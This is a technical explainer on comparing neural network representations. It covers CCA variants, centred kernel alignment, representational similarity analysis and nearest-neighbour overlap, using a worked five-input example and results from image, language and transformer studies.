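# Comparing neural network representations with CKA, mutual nearest neighbours, CKNNA and information imbalance

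## How the representations of two networks can be compared

Each layer of a neural network represents an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, as vectors (lists of numbers). A representational similarity measure scores how similarly two networks, or two layers of one network, represent the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, listed questions that such a score could help answer: whether networks of the same design learn similar representations from different random starting weights, which layers of one design correspond to which layers of another, and how much representations change with the training data. Four scores recur in recent work: centred kernel alignment (CKA), the overlap of nearest neighbours (mutual kNN), a hybrid of the two (CKNNA), and the information imbalance, which uses the ranks of neighbours.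 They differ considerably in what they count as agreement, but all four compare how the inputs relate to one another within each network, rather than comparing the two networks' vectors directly.

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have a practical use for such scores. They usually work on one model at a time and may find, for example, a direction in its activations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, point out that such a finding is not evidence about any other model, so researchers rebuild the tool from scratch for the next one. Whether they need to depends on universality, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In its weak form, different models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently,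 so even a complete account of one model may fail to generalise if only this form holds. In its strong form, the models' representations also converge, and detailed findings should then transfer more readily. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from similarity scores, and Barez and colleagues note that recent studies have found this evidence fragile.

Researchers can also compare two networks without a similarity score, by testing whether tools built for one work in the other. Armstrong and colleagues fitted linear maps between the activations of language models on unlabelled prompts, then used the maps to transfer tools between models, for up to 110 ordered pairs among 11 models. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction for correct answers gave 16% of the improvement from the target model's own direction on one question set, and 77% on another. When the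 researchers added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool is used on, these figures rose to 88% and 98%. With such prompts included, a transferred probe for positive and negative reviews reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for the target's own probe. How well two models appeared to correspond therefore depended heavily on the inputs, as similarity scores also do.

### From an input to one vector

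Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define a representation as a table of the activity in one layer of a network on a fixed list of inputs. The rest of this report uses their definition and calls the list of inputs the evaluation set. Each of the table's $n$ rows is the vector for one input, and each of its $d$ columns holds the activity of one unit (a neuron) across all the inputs. For example, a thousand sentences and a layer of 768 units give a table of 1,000 rows and 768 columns.

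This definition assumes one vector per input, but most current networks produce several. A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for each token at every layer. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore has twenty vectors per layer, which researchers must reduce to one, a step called pooling. They can keep the last token's vector, since in a model that reads from left to right only that position has access to the whole text, or they can average over all tokens. Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra position that corresponds to no part of the image but gathers information about all of it, so its vector can represent the image. Convolutional networks produce a grid of activations, which researchers can flatten into one long vector.

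The choice of pooling can decide the result. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that capable networks are converging on one shared representation of reality. They used the class token for vision models and the average over tokens for language models. When they used only the last token for language models, they found no strong sign of agreement between the two kinds of model. When they put the caption into a prompt that asked what the image showed, the last token gave trends similar to the average, with slightly lower scores. Armstrong and colleagues, however, used the last token throughout, and their tools carried over well. A low score may therefore come from the pooling rather than a real difference between the networks.

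### Why the columns do not correspond

Two tables for the same inputs can't be compared by matching columns with the same number, even if the two networks have identical designs, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. Networks of different designs also often have layers of different widths, so some columns would have no partner.

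In a transformer's residual stream, the axes themselves are arbitrary, as well as their order. The residual stream is the running vector that each block of the network reads and adds to, and researchers usually take their representations from it. Because no operation there singles out individual axes, one can rotate the whole coordinate system and preserve the computation, as Barez and colleagues explain. A concept may therefore lie along any direction and need not belong to a single column. The hidden units inside a block do have meaningful axes, because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, but their order is still arbitrary.

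One remedy is to search for a rotation or linear map that brings one table as close as possible to the other, and a family of measures does this. Kornblith and colleagues instead proposed measuring the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, then comparing the two sets of similarities. Both networks receive the same inputs, so the similarities correspond pair by pair without any fitting. Neuroscientists had already used this approach to compare brain areas, individuals and species, whose cells could not be matched one to one.

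### Four records of the relations among inputs

For example, five inputs a, b, c, d and e pass through two networks. Each network assigns each input a single number ($d = 1$), so the inputs lie on a line.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Position in B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 20 |

The kernel matrix, also known as the Gram matrix, is the fullest record of how the inputs relate. Its entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is their similarity, most simply the inner product of their vectors, $K_{ij} = \langle x_i, x_j \rangle$. For c and d, the inner product is 3 × 7 = 21 in A and 1 × 8 = 8 in B. The matrix is $n \times n$ whatever the layer's width, so layers of different widths can be compared.

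Distances follow from the kernel matrix. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, write the squared distance as $D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. For c and d in A this is 9 + 49 − 42 = 16, a distance of 4. The full distances in A are:

| A | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| d | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
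| e | 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

And in B:

| B | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| d | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| e | 20 | 17 | 19 | 12 | 0 |

A coarser record keeps only the order of the distances from each input. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, define the rank of $j$ relative to $i$ by sorting all the other points by their distance from $i$: the nearest has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Each row below contains the ranks relative to the input at its left, first in A:

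| A | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| d | 4 | 3 | 1 | – | 2 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |

And in B:

| B | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 4 |
| d | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 4 |
| e | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – |

Unlike distances, ranks need not be symmetric. In A, c is the nearest neighbour of d, but d is the third-nearest neighbour of c, because a and b are closer to c.

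The coarsest of the four records is the set of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours, ignoring their order. With $k = 2$, the neighbours of a are b and c in both representations, although b comes first in A and c comes first in B. The sets for b and for c are also the same in both representations. The sets differ for d, whose neighbours are c and e in A but b and c in B, and for e, whose neighbours are c and d in A but b and d in B.

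Each step down this list discards information. The kernel matrix already omits the orientation of the axes, which is why it is used. The distances also omit the location of the origin. Adding 100 to every position in A changes the kernel matrix but not the distances. This loss rarely matters, because once a representation is centred by subtracting its average vector, the kernel matrix and the distances determine each other. CKA centres its kernel matrices in this way. The ranks omit much more. For example, moving e in B from 20 to 200 changes none of them.

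Shi and colleagues prove in general that, when no two distances are equal, distances determine ranks and ranks determine neighbour sets. They also add a step between distances and ranks, which is the order of all the distances in the whole table. The ranks from each input compare only distances that share an end point, so they don't directly compare, say, the distance from a to b with the distance from d to e. Two networks with identical distances must therefore have identical neighbour sets, but the converse need not hold. This reasoning applies only to exact matches. Real networks match only in part, and then a high score on distances does not guarantee a high score on neighbours.

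Keeping only the order loses less information than it seems to, according to Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. The number of constraints that the order imposes grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of inputs. Under suitable conditions, as the number of inputs becomes very large, the order fixes the whole arrangement up to changes such as rotation and uniform scaling. With five points, e can move from 20 to 200 without changing any rank, but among thousands of points it would soon pass some other distance and change one. Soares and colleagues also prove that two representations without ties agree on all ranks exactly when they agree on the neighbour sets for every $k$ from 1 to $n - 2$, so the neighbour sets lose information because researchers pick one $k$.

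Much of the recent dispute is about where along this chain two networks stop agreeing. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate which inputs are related from the numerical distances between them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, similarly distinguish "who is near whom" from distances. The distinction matters because a rise in a score is evidence only about the relations used to compute it.

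### What a score should ignore

A score is invariant to a change if applying that change to either representation leaves the score the same. Klabunde and colleagues define a score $m$ as invariant to a group of transformations if $m(X, Y) = m(\varphi(X), \varphi'(Y))$ for all $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ in the group. Such a score cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by one of these transformations. The transformations usually considered affect the relations among inputs as follows, with neighbours determined by Euclidean distance.

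| Change | Distances | Ranks and neighbour sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the columns | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rotation or reflection | unchanged | unchanged |
| Adding one vector to every row | unchanged | unchanged |
| Uniform scaling | all multiplied by one factor | unchanged |
| Any invertible linear map | can change unevenly | can change |
| Order-preserving change of distances | changed, in the same order | unchanged |

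Nearly everyone wants a similarity score to ignore the order of the columns. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should also ignore rotation and uniform scaling. For networks with suitable random starting weights, a fixed rotation of the activations doesn't change the distribution of training paths, so it would be odd if it changed the score. But rotation can matter when the axes have fixed meanings. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors with an axis that runs from "bright" to "dark", and rotating them destroys the meaning the researcher cares about.

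It is more contentious whether a similarity score should ignore every invertible linear map, including those that stretch some directions and squeeze others. A reasonable argument for ignoring them is that the next layer multiplies the representation $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, so replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product and the network's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections. First, they prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a score with this invariance gives the same value to every representation of full rank. For example, if five inputs have linearly independent vectors in five dimensions, some invertible map carries them onto any other five independent vectors, so the score cannot distinguish the two sets. Many layers have thousands of units, and evaluation sets of about a thousand inputs are common. Second,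 they argue that stretching matters in practice. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar principal components (the directions along which the inputs vary most), and a score that ignores scale gives these no more weight than directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

The same kind of choice arises when distances change but keep their order. A score built on ranks or neighbour sets does not change, which protects it from a few extreme inputs, as when e moves to 200. Shi and colleagues show that CKA can fall when such a change alters every distance but leaves every neighbour set intact. Ranks or neighbour sets are enough to tell which inputs two networks place close together, but a claim that two networks share the same distances needs a score that depends on those distances.

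### Comparing networks that take different inputs

A vision model and a language model take different inputs, but they can be compared using paired data. Huh and colleagues passed images from Wikipedia through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then formed a kernel matrix from each model's vectors. Each entry of the first matrix is the inner product of the vision model's vectors for two images. The matching entry of the second is the inner product of the language model's vectors for those images' captions.

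Neither matrix compares an image vector with a caption vector. The only link between the two models is that row $i$ of one table and row $i$ of the other come from the same image-caption pair. In the five-point example, a to e can be five captioned photographs, with A from the vision model and B from the language model. If the two photographs closest together in A also have the captions closest together in B, the models agree to that extent.

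Pairing images with captions limits the comparison, because a caption describes only part of an image. Two photographs may have similar lighting and composition but captions that describe different things. Huh and colleagues similarly note that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour, and they accept that such gaps may prevent two kinds of data from ever leading to identical representations. Imperfect agreement between a vision model and a language model may therefore be due to the captions as much as to the models.

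## 2017 to 2019: from canonical correlation to centred kernel alignment

In 2017 and 2018 the standard tool for comparing two layers was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method for relating two sets of variables measured on the same cases. Given two representations $X$ and $Y$, CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the evaluation set. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as the narrower layer has dimensions. This gives correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1, and the similarity score is their mean or the mean of their squares.

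In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues brought CCA to deep networks because its results are unaffected by invertible linear maps, so it can compare layers whose units have no natural correspondence. But plain CCA counts all directions equally, and they found that many directions with little variance are mostly noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore reduces each table to the principal components that explain 99% of its variance, then runs CCA on these. They tested it on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one layer of 512 units, 25 of the directions SVCCA found gave nearly the accuracy of the full layer. They also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the layers nearest the input settled first.

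Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that a plain mean still underestimates similarity. Many of the correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, which suggested that the directions behind them were noise. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation $\rho_i$ a weight proportional to $\sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|$, where $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, so directions that account for more of the layer's activity count more. They used PWCCA to compare five networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with five trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more like one another than the memorising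 networks were. Two memorising networks resembled each other only about as much as either resembled a network trained on correct labels.

### The case against ignoring every linear map

All of these methods ignore invertible linear maps at least in part, and Kornblith and colleagues objected to that property itself. They proved that a score that ignores all such maps can't tell full-rank representations apart when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. To see why, let $X$ and $Y$ be any two $n \times p$ tables of rank $n$, so that $p \geq n$. Adding $p - n$ rows to each, chosen so that all $p$ rows are linearly independent, gives two invertible $p \times p$ matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible, and $XA = Y$. A score that ignores $A$ must therefore give $X$ and $Y$ the same similarity to any third representation.

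When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, CCA gives it a perfect score against any other layer, because a weighted sum of its units' activations can reproduce any pattern of values over the inputs. Collecting more inputs does not always solve this, since some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are examples in the training set.

Kornblith and colleagues also argued that training depends on scale. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching a layer's activations therefore changes what the network learns afterwards, even if the weights are adjusted to cancel the stretch's immediate effect.

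### Building CKA from two kernel matrices

Before centred kernel alignment was applied to neural networks, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh used it in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) to choose a kernel (a similarity function) for a learning task. They compared each candidate's kernel matrix with one computed from the correct labels. Kornblith and colleagues applied the same formula to the kernel matrices of two layers.

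The calculation starts from $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, the inner products of every two inputs in each representation. The next step is centring, which subtracts the average vector from every row of $X$ and of $Y$. The same operation on the kernel matrix is $\tilde K = HKH$, with $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. It subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry and adds back the overall mean. In the five-point example the average position is 4.6 in A and 6.4 in B, so the centred positions are:

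| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, centred | −4.6 | −3.6 | −1.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| B, centred | −6.4 | −3.4 | −5.4 | 1.6 | 13.6 |

Without centring, the location of the origin can determine the score. The uncentred alignment of A and B is 0.95. Adding 100 to every position in A lowers it to 0.47, and adding 100 to every position in both raises it to 0.999, though the distances within each stay the same. Cortes and colleagues found that centring also matters in practice. On five datasets, the centred alignment of a kernel with the labels had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the kernel's performance. Uncentred alignment did nearly as well on three datasets, but on one its correlation was −0.45.

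The third step multiplies the matching entries of the two centred matrices and adds up the products. This gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians had devised to test whether two variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2} \sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij} \tilde L_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

A product is positive when both centred matrices give a pair the same sign, and negative when they give it opposite signs. For c and d, the centred entry is −1.6 × 2.4 = −3.84 in A and −5.4 × 1.6 = −8.64 in B, so the product is about 33. The full set of products, rounded, is:

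| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 867 | 360 | 254 | 113 | 2,963 |
| b | 360 | 150 | 106 | 47 | 1,232 |
| c | 254 | 106 | 75 | 33 | 870 |
| d | 113 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 386 |
| e | 2,963 | 1,232 | 870 | 386 | 10,128 |

They add up to 23,963, and dividing by $(5-1)^2 = 16$ gives an HSIC of about 1,498. This number means little on its own, because doubling every activation in one layer would multiply it by four. The last step removes the dependence on scale. It divides the HSIC of the two matrices by the geometric mean of each matrix's HSIC with itself, and the factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel:

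$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij} \tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

In the example, HSIC is about 590 for A with itself and 4,529 for B with itself, so CKA is 1,498 / 1,635, or about 0.92. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the matrices are proportional. For one-dimensional representations, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions.

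Most of this 0.92 comes from one input. The row and column of e hold 88% of the total, including 42% from the product of e with itself. Without e, CKA falls to 0.77. With only a, b and c it is 0.02, because the two representations disagree about whether b or c is closer to a. Yet removing that disagreement by swapping b and c in B, which puts all five inputs in the same order as in A, would raise the full score only from 0.92 to 0.96. Moving e in B from 20 to 200 instead would change no neighbour rank but lower the score from 0.92 to 0.73. Linear CKA can therefore be high even when two representations disagree about near neighbours. Researchers later showed how far a few outliers can move the score in real networks.

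### Why directions of large variance count most

There is a second way to compute linear CKA, from the columns of the tables instead of the rows. If $X$ and $Y$ are centred,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is, up to a constant, the covariance of one unit in one layer with one unit in the other. So adding up agreement over all pairs of inputs gives the same result as adding up squared covariances over all pairs of units. This form is also cheaper when there are many more inputs than units, because it avoids the $n \times n$ matrices.

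Kornblith and colleagues then rewrote both CKA and CCA in terms of principal components. Let $u_i$ be the pattern of the $i$-th component of $X$ across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be proportional to the variance along it. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2$$

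where $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is the mean squared canonical correlation and $p_1$ is the width of the narrower layer. The two scores add up the same overlaps between components, but CKA weights each overlap by the variance on both sides.

Suppose two representations each have one wide direction and one narrow one, with nine times as much variance along the wide direction. If the representations match along the wide direction and are unrelated along the narrow one, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. If they match only along the narrow direction, CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

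This weighting is useful if the high-variance directions carry the information the network uses. They seemed to in Kornblith and colleagues' image networks. In the 64-unit layer before the output, two networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes, made up mainly of their largest components. But directions can also have high variance without being relevant. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) includes a derivation in which one of two identical representations receives strong random noise. Linear CKA between them falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ or below, for $k$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, although the noisy representation still contains everything in the original. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.1.

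### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists also compare pairwise similarities, in a method they call representational similarity analysis (RSA). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers represent each brain region or model by a matrix of the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, then compare these matrices. *Representational maps in the brain* recounts an influential use of RSA, in which Kriegeskorte and coworkers compared human brain scans with single-cell recordings from monkeys, using a wide range of images of animate and inanimate objects.

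RSA and CKA usually give different numbers, but *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that they are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. The two are linked because multiplying the matrix of squared distances by −½ and then centring it gives exactly the centred linear kernel matrix, an identity that *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) also proves. For c and d in A, the squared distance is 16, so the entry before centring is −8. Subtracting the row and column means (−11 and −12.6) and adding the overall mean (−19.44) gives −3.84, the same value as before.

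Linear CKA therefore compares squared distances, and the squaring is one reason a distant point like e has so much influence. In practice, it and RSA still differ in the choice of dissimilarity. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that RSA often uses a dissimilarity based on correlation or cosine.

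### Gaussian kernels and locality

The formula for CKA works with other kernels too. Kornblith and colleagues also tried the Gaussian kernel, known as the RBF kernel:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Its value is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. They set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that uniform scaling of a layer makes no difference. The fraction determines which pairs still register as similar:

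| $\sigma$ as a fraction of the median distance | Pair at half the median distance | Pair at the median distance | Pair at twice the median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.000004 | practically 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.044 | 0.000004 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.044 |

At 0.2, at least half of all pairs have a similarity of practically zero, and the score depends on which inputs are close together. In the five-point example, Gaussian CKA at this bandwidth is 0.81 whether e in B is at 20 or at 200, because both positions are too far from the other points. But a bandwidth is a radius, not a number of neighbours, so an isolated input may have none. If $\sigma$ shrinks much further, every input is similar only to itself and both kernel matrices approach the identity matrix. CKA then approaches 1 for any two representations without duplicate vectors, which makes it uninformative.

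Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth $\sigma$ grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. A large $\sigma$ makes the exponent $u$ small, so $e^{-u}$ is close to $1 - u$. Centring removes the constant, which leaves the squared distances and hence the linear kernel. Alvarez explains that the bandwidth needed depends on the ratio of the largest distance to the median distance, so data with far-off points need a larger $\sigma$.

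### Matching layers across random starts

To choose between scores, Kornblith and colleagues needed a case where the right answer was known. They reasoned that if two networks of the same design start from different random weights, each layer in one should be most similar to the same layer in the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks, each with ten layers, on CIFAR-10. For every layer except the output layer, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often it was the corresponding one. A random guess among the nine remaining layers would be right about 11% of the time.

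They ran the same test on ten transformers, each with twelve sublayers and trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens as inputs. The transformer figures below are for vectors taken after each sublayer's output is added to the residual stream.

| Method | Convolutional networks (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
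| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, 0.2 of median | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian CKA, 0.4 of median | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, 0.8 of median | 99.3 | 90.0 |

The result for convolutional networks justified using CKA. Normalisation was essential, since linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without it, found the right layer 22.2% of the time. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) ranked CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

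CCA probably did so badly here because it gives the many low-variance directions as much weight as the few that the networks share. The theorem about dimensions does not explain the result, because the widest layers had at most 16,384 units (16 channels over 32 × 32 positions), fewer than the 50,000 training images used.

An appendix to the paper reports a different ranking for transformers, in which Gaussian CKA with a medium bandwidth did best and linear CKA did worse than either version of CCA. Kornblith and colleagues also took vectors at three other points in each sublayer, and linear CKA beat the mean squared version of CCA at only one of them. The evidence for linear CKA over CCA thus came mainly from small image networks, while most later comparisons have used transformers. The test also checks only whether a score ranks the corresponding layer first, so it can't establish whether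 a CKA of 0.8 means two layers are alike in any absolute sense.

### Width, depth and training data in 2019

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to study how design affects representations. They made convolutional networks deeper by repeating layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the layers raised accuracy from 94.1% to 95.0%, but repeating them four and eight times lowered it to 93.2% and 91.9%. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last one, which suggested that these layers contributed little. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations supported this reading, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through that network but improved with depth in the shallower ones. Residual networks, whose blocks add their output to a running total, showed no such stagnation. After comparing networks of different depths,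 the researchers concluded that extra layers are in effect inserted between the existing ones.

They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, and the later ones less so. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so the networks' design alone didn't explain the agreement.

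They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations. CKA between networks from different random starts approached 1 as the number of channels grew to 4,096, and early layers needed fewer channels than later ones to reach that level. Morcos and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with PWCCA, comparing random subsets of 128 channels to keep the sizes equal. In their experiment, the wider, more similar networks were also more accurate on new images, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and CCA distance. The agreement between two different scores supported the finding, but Murphy and colleagues showed that standard CKA also moves towards 1 for unrelated random data when units far outnumber inputs, so some of the rise with width may have come from the score itself.

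## 2016 to 2022: shared neighbours, neighbour ranks and the information imbalance

Linear CKA adds up agreement over every pair of inputs, so a few distant inputs can dominate the score. Another line of work compares only which inputs lie closest to one another. It began with word embeddings, which assign each word a vector so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Two training runs produce vectors with unrelated axes, so comparing a word's two vectors directly is meaningless, but we can compare its lists of neighbours from the two runs.

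Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, used neighbours to measure how word meanings changed between decades. They pooled a word's nearest neighbours from two decades, then compared the word's similarities to the pooled words in each decade. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, only counted shared neighbours. They defined a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. Many words were unstable, including some that occurred 100 to 200 times in the training text.

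### The overlap formula and its chance baseline

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, applied the same count to the layers of image networks and averaged it over all inputs. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in representation A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for B. The score is

$$m_k(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

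The measure is 1 when every input has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both representations. Doimo and colleagues called it the neighbourhood overlap, and Huh and colleagues later called it mutual kNN, short for mutual $k$-nearest neighbours.

Elsewhere, two points in a single space are often called mutual neighbours if each is on the other's list. In representation A of the five-point example, a and b are mutual in this sense at $k = 1$, but c and b are not, because b is the nearest neighbour of c while a is the nearest neighbour of b. The overlap does not require c to be on b's list, only that b is on c's list in both A and B.

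Two unrelated representations still share some neighbours by luck. To find out how many, suppose someone shuffles the rows of B at random. Any two inputs $i$ and $j$ are then equally likely to land on any ordered pair of rows. There are $n(n-1)$ such pairs, and in $nk$ of them the second row is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the first. So each of $i$'s neighbours in A has a probability of

$$\frac{nk}{n(n-1)} = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

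of also being a neighbour of $i$ in the shuffled B, and this is the expected score. The shape of the two representations makes no difference to it. With $k = 10$, the chance baseline is about 0.01 for 1,000 inputs and 0.10 for 100 inputs, so a score of 0.10 is ten times chance in one case and no better than chance in the other.

The overlap ignores the distances to the neighbours and their order, so two representations can rank the same ten neighbours in opposite orders and still score 1. It also ignores everything beyond the $k$-th neighbour. With $k = 10$, a neighbour in A that ranks eleventh in B adds nothing to the score, just like one that ranks last, so a low overlap doesn't show how far the neighbours have moved. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, argue that this cut-off makes overlap scores very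 low even when the neighbours have barely moved.

### How neighbours change through an image network

Doimo and colleagues studied where in a network images of the same class come together. They used ResNet152, a 152-layer convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They evaluated it on 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 randomly chosen classes, and set $k$ to 30, a tenth of the images per class. The images came from the network's training set, so the grouping may be tidier than for new photographs.

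They first compared each layer with the output. The overlap stayed close to zero up to layer 142, then rose to 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152. They also counted how many of an image's 30 neighbours belonged to its own class. That share rose from 0.10 to 0.72 over the same final layers. Comparing neighbouring layers with each other showed where the reshuffling happened:

| Layers compared | Overlap |
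|---|---|
| Input and first layer | about 0.2 |
| Successive layers up to 142 | about 0.95 |
| One step at layer 142 | 0.55 |
| One step at layer 151 | 0.61 |

In the long middle stretch, half of an image's neighbours changed over 20 to 30 layers. At layer 142, nearly half changed in one step. The researchers compared this to nucleation, in which crystals suddenly form in a liquid. They found the same late, sharp rise in same-class neighbours in all six networks they tested, from two families of designs. With simpler datasets such as CIFAR-10, the rise was more gradual, so the sharpness probably depends on how complex the classification task is.

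In the same network, tested on a smaller set of 5,000 images, linear CKA with the output rose steadily from the early layers, while the overlap stayed low until near the end. Doimo and colleagues explain the difference by how the images group together. By layer 97 the images had begun to separate into two large groups, mostly animals and mostly artefacts. This division remains in the output, which raises linear CKA. But an image of a terrier may be grouped with thousands of other animals without being close to any of the 30 images that are its nearest neighbours in the output, so the overlap remains near zero.

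Gaussian CKA can behave like either score, depending on its bandwidth. Doimo and colleagues set the bandwidth to 0.2 times the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour, which gave a curve close to that of the overlap. As they widened the bandwidth, the late transition became less sharp. Kornblith and colleagues had used fractions of the median distance between all inputs, which is a much larger unit. Differences in scale therefore partly explain why earlier studies reported a steady change and Doimo and colleagues reported a sudden one.

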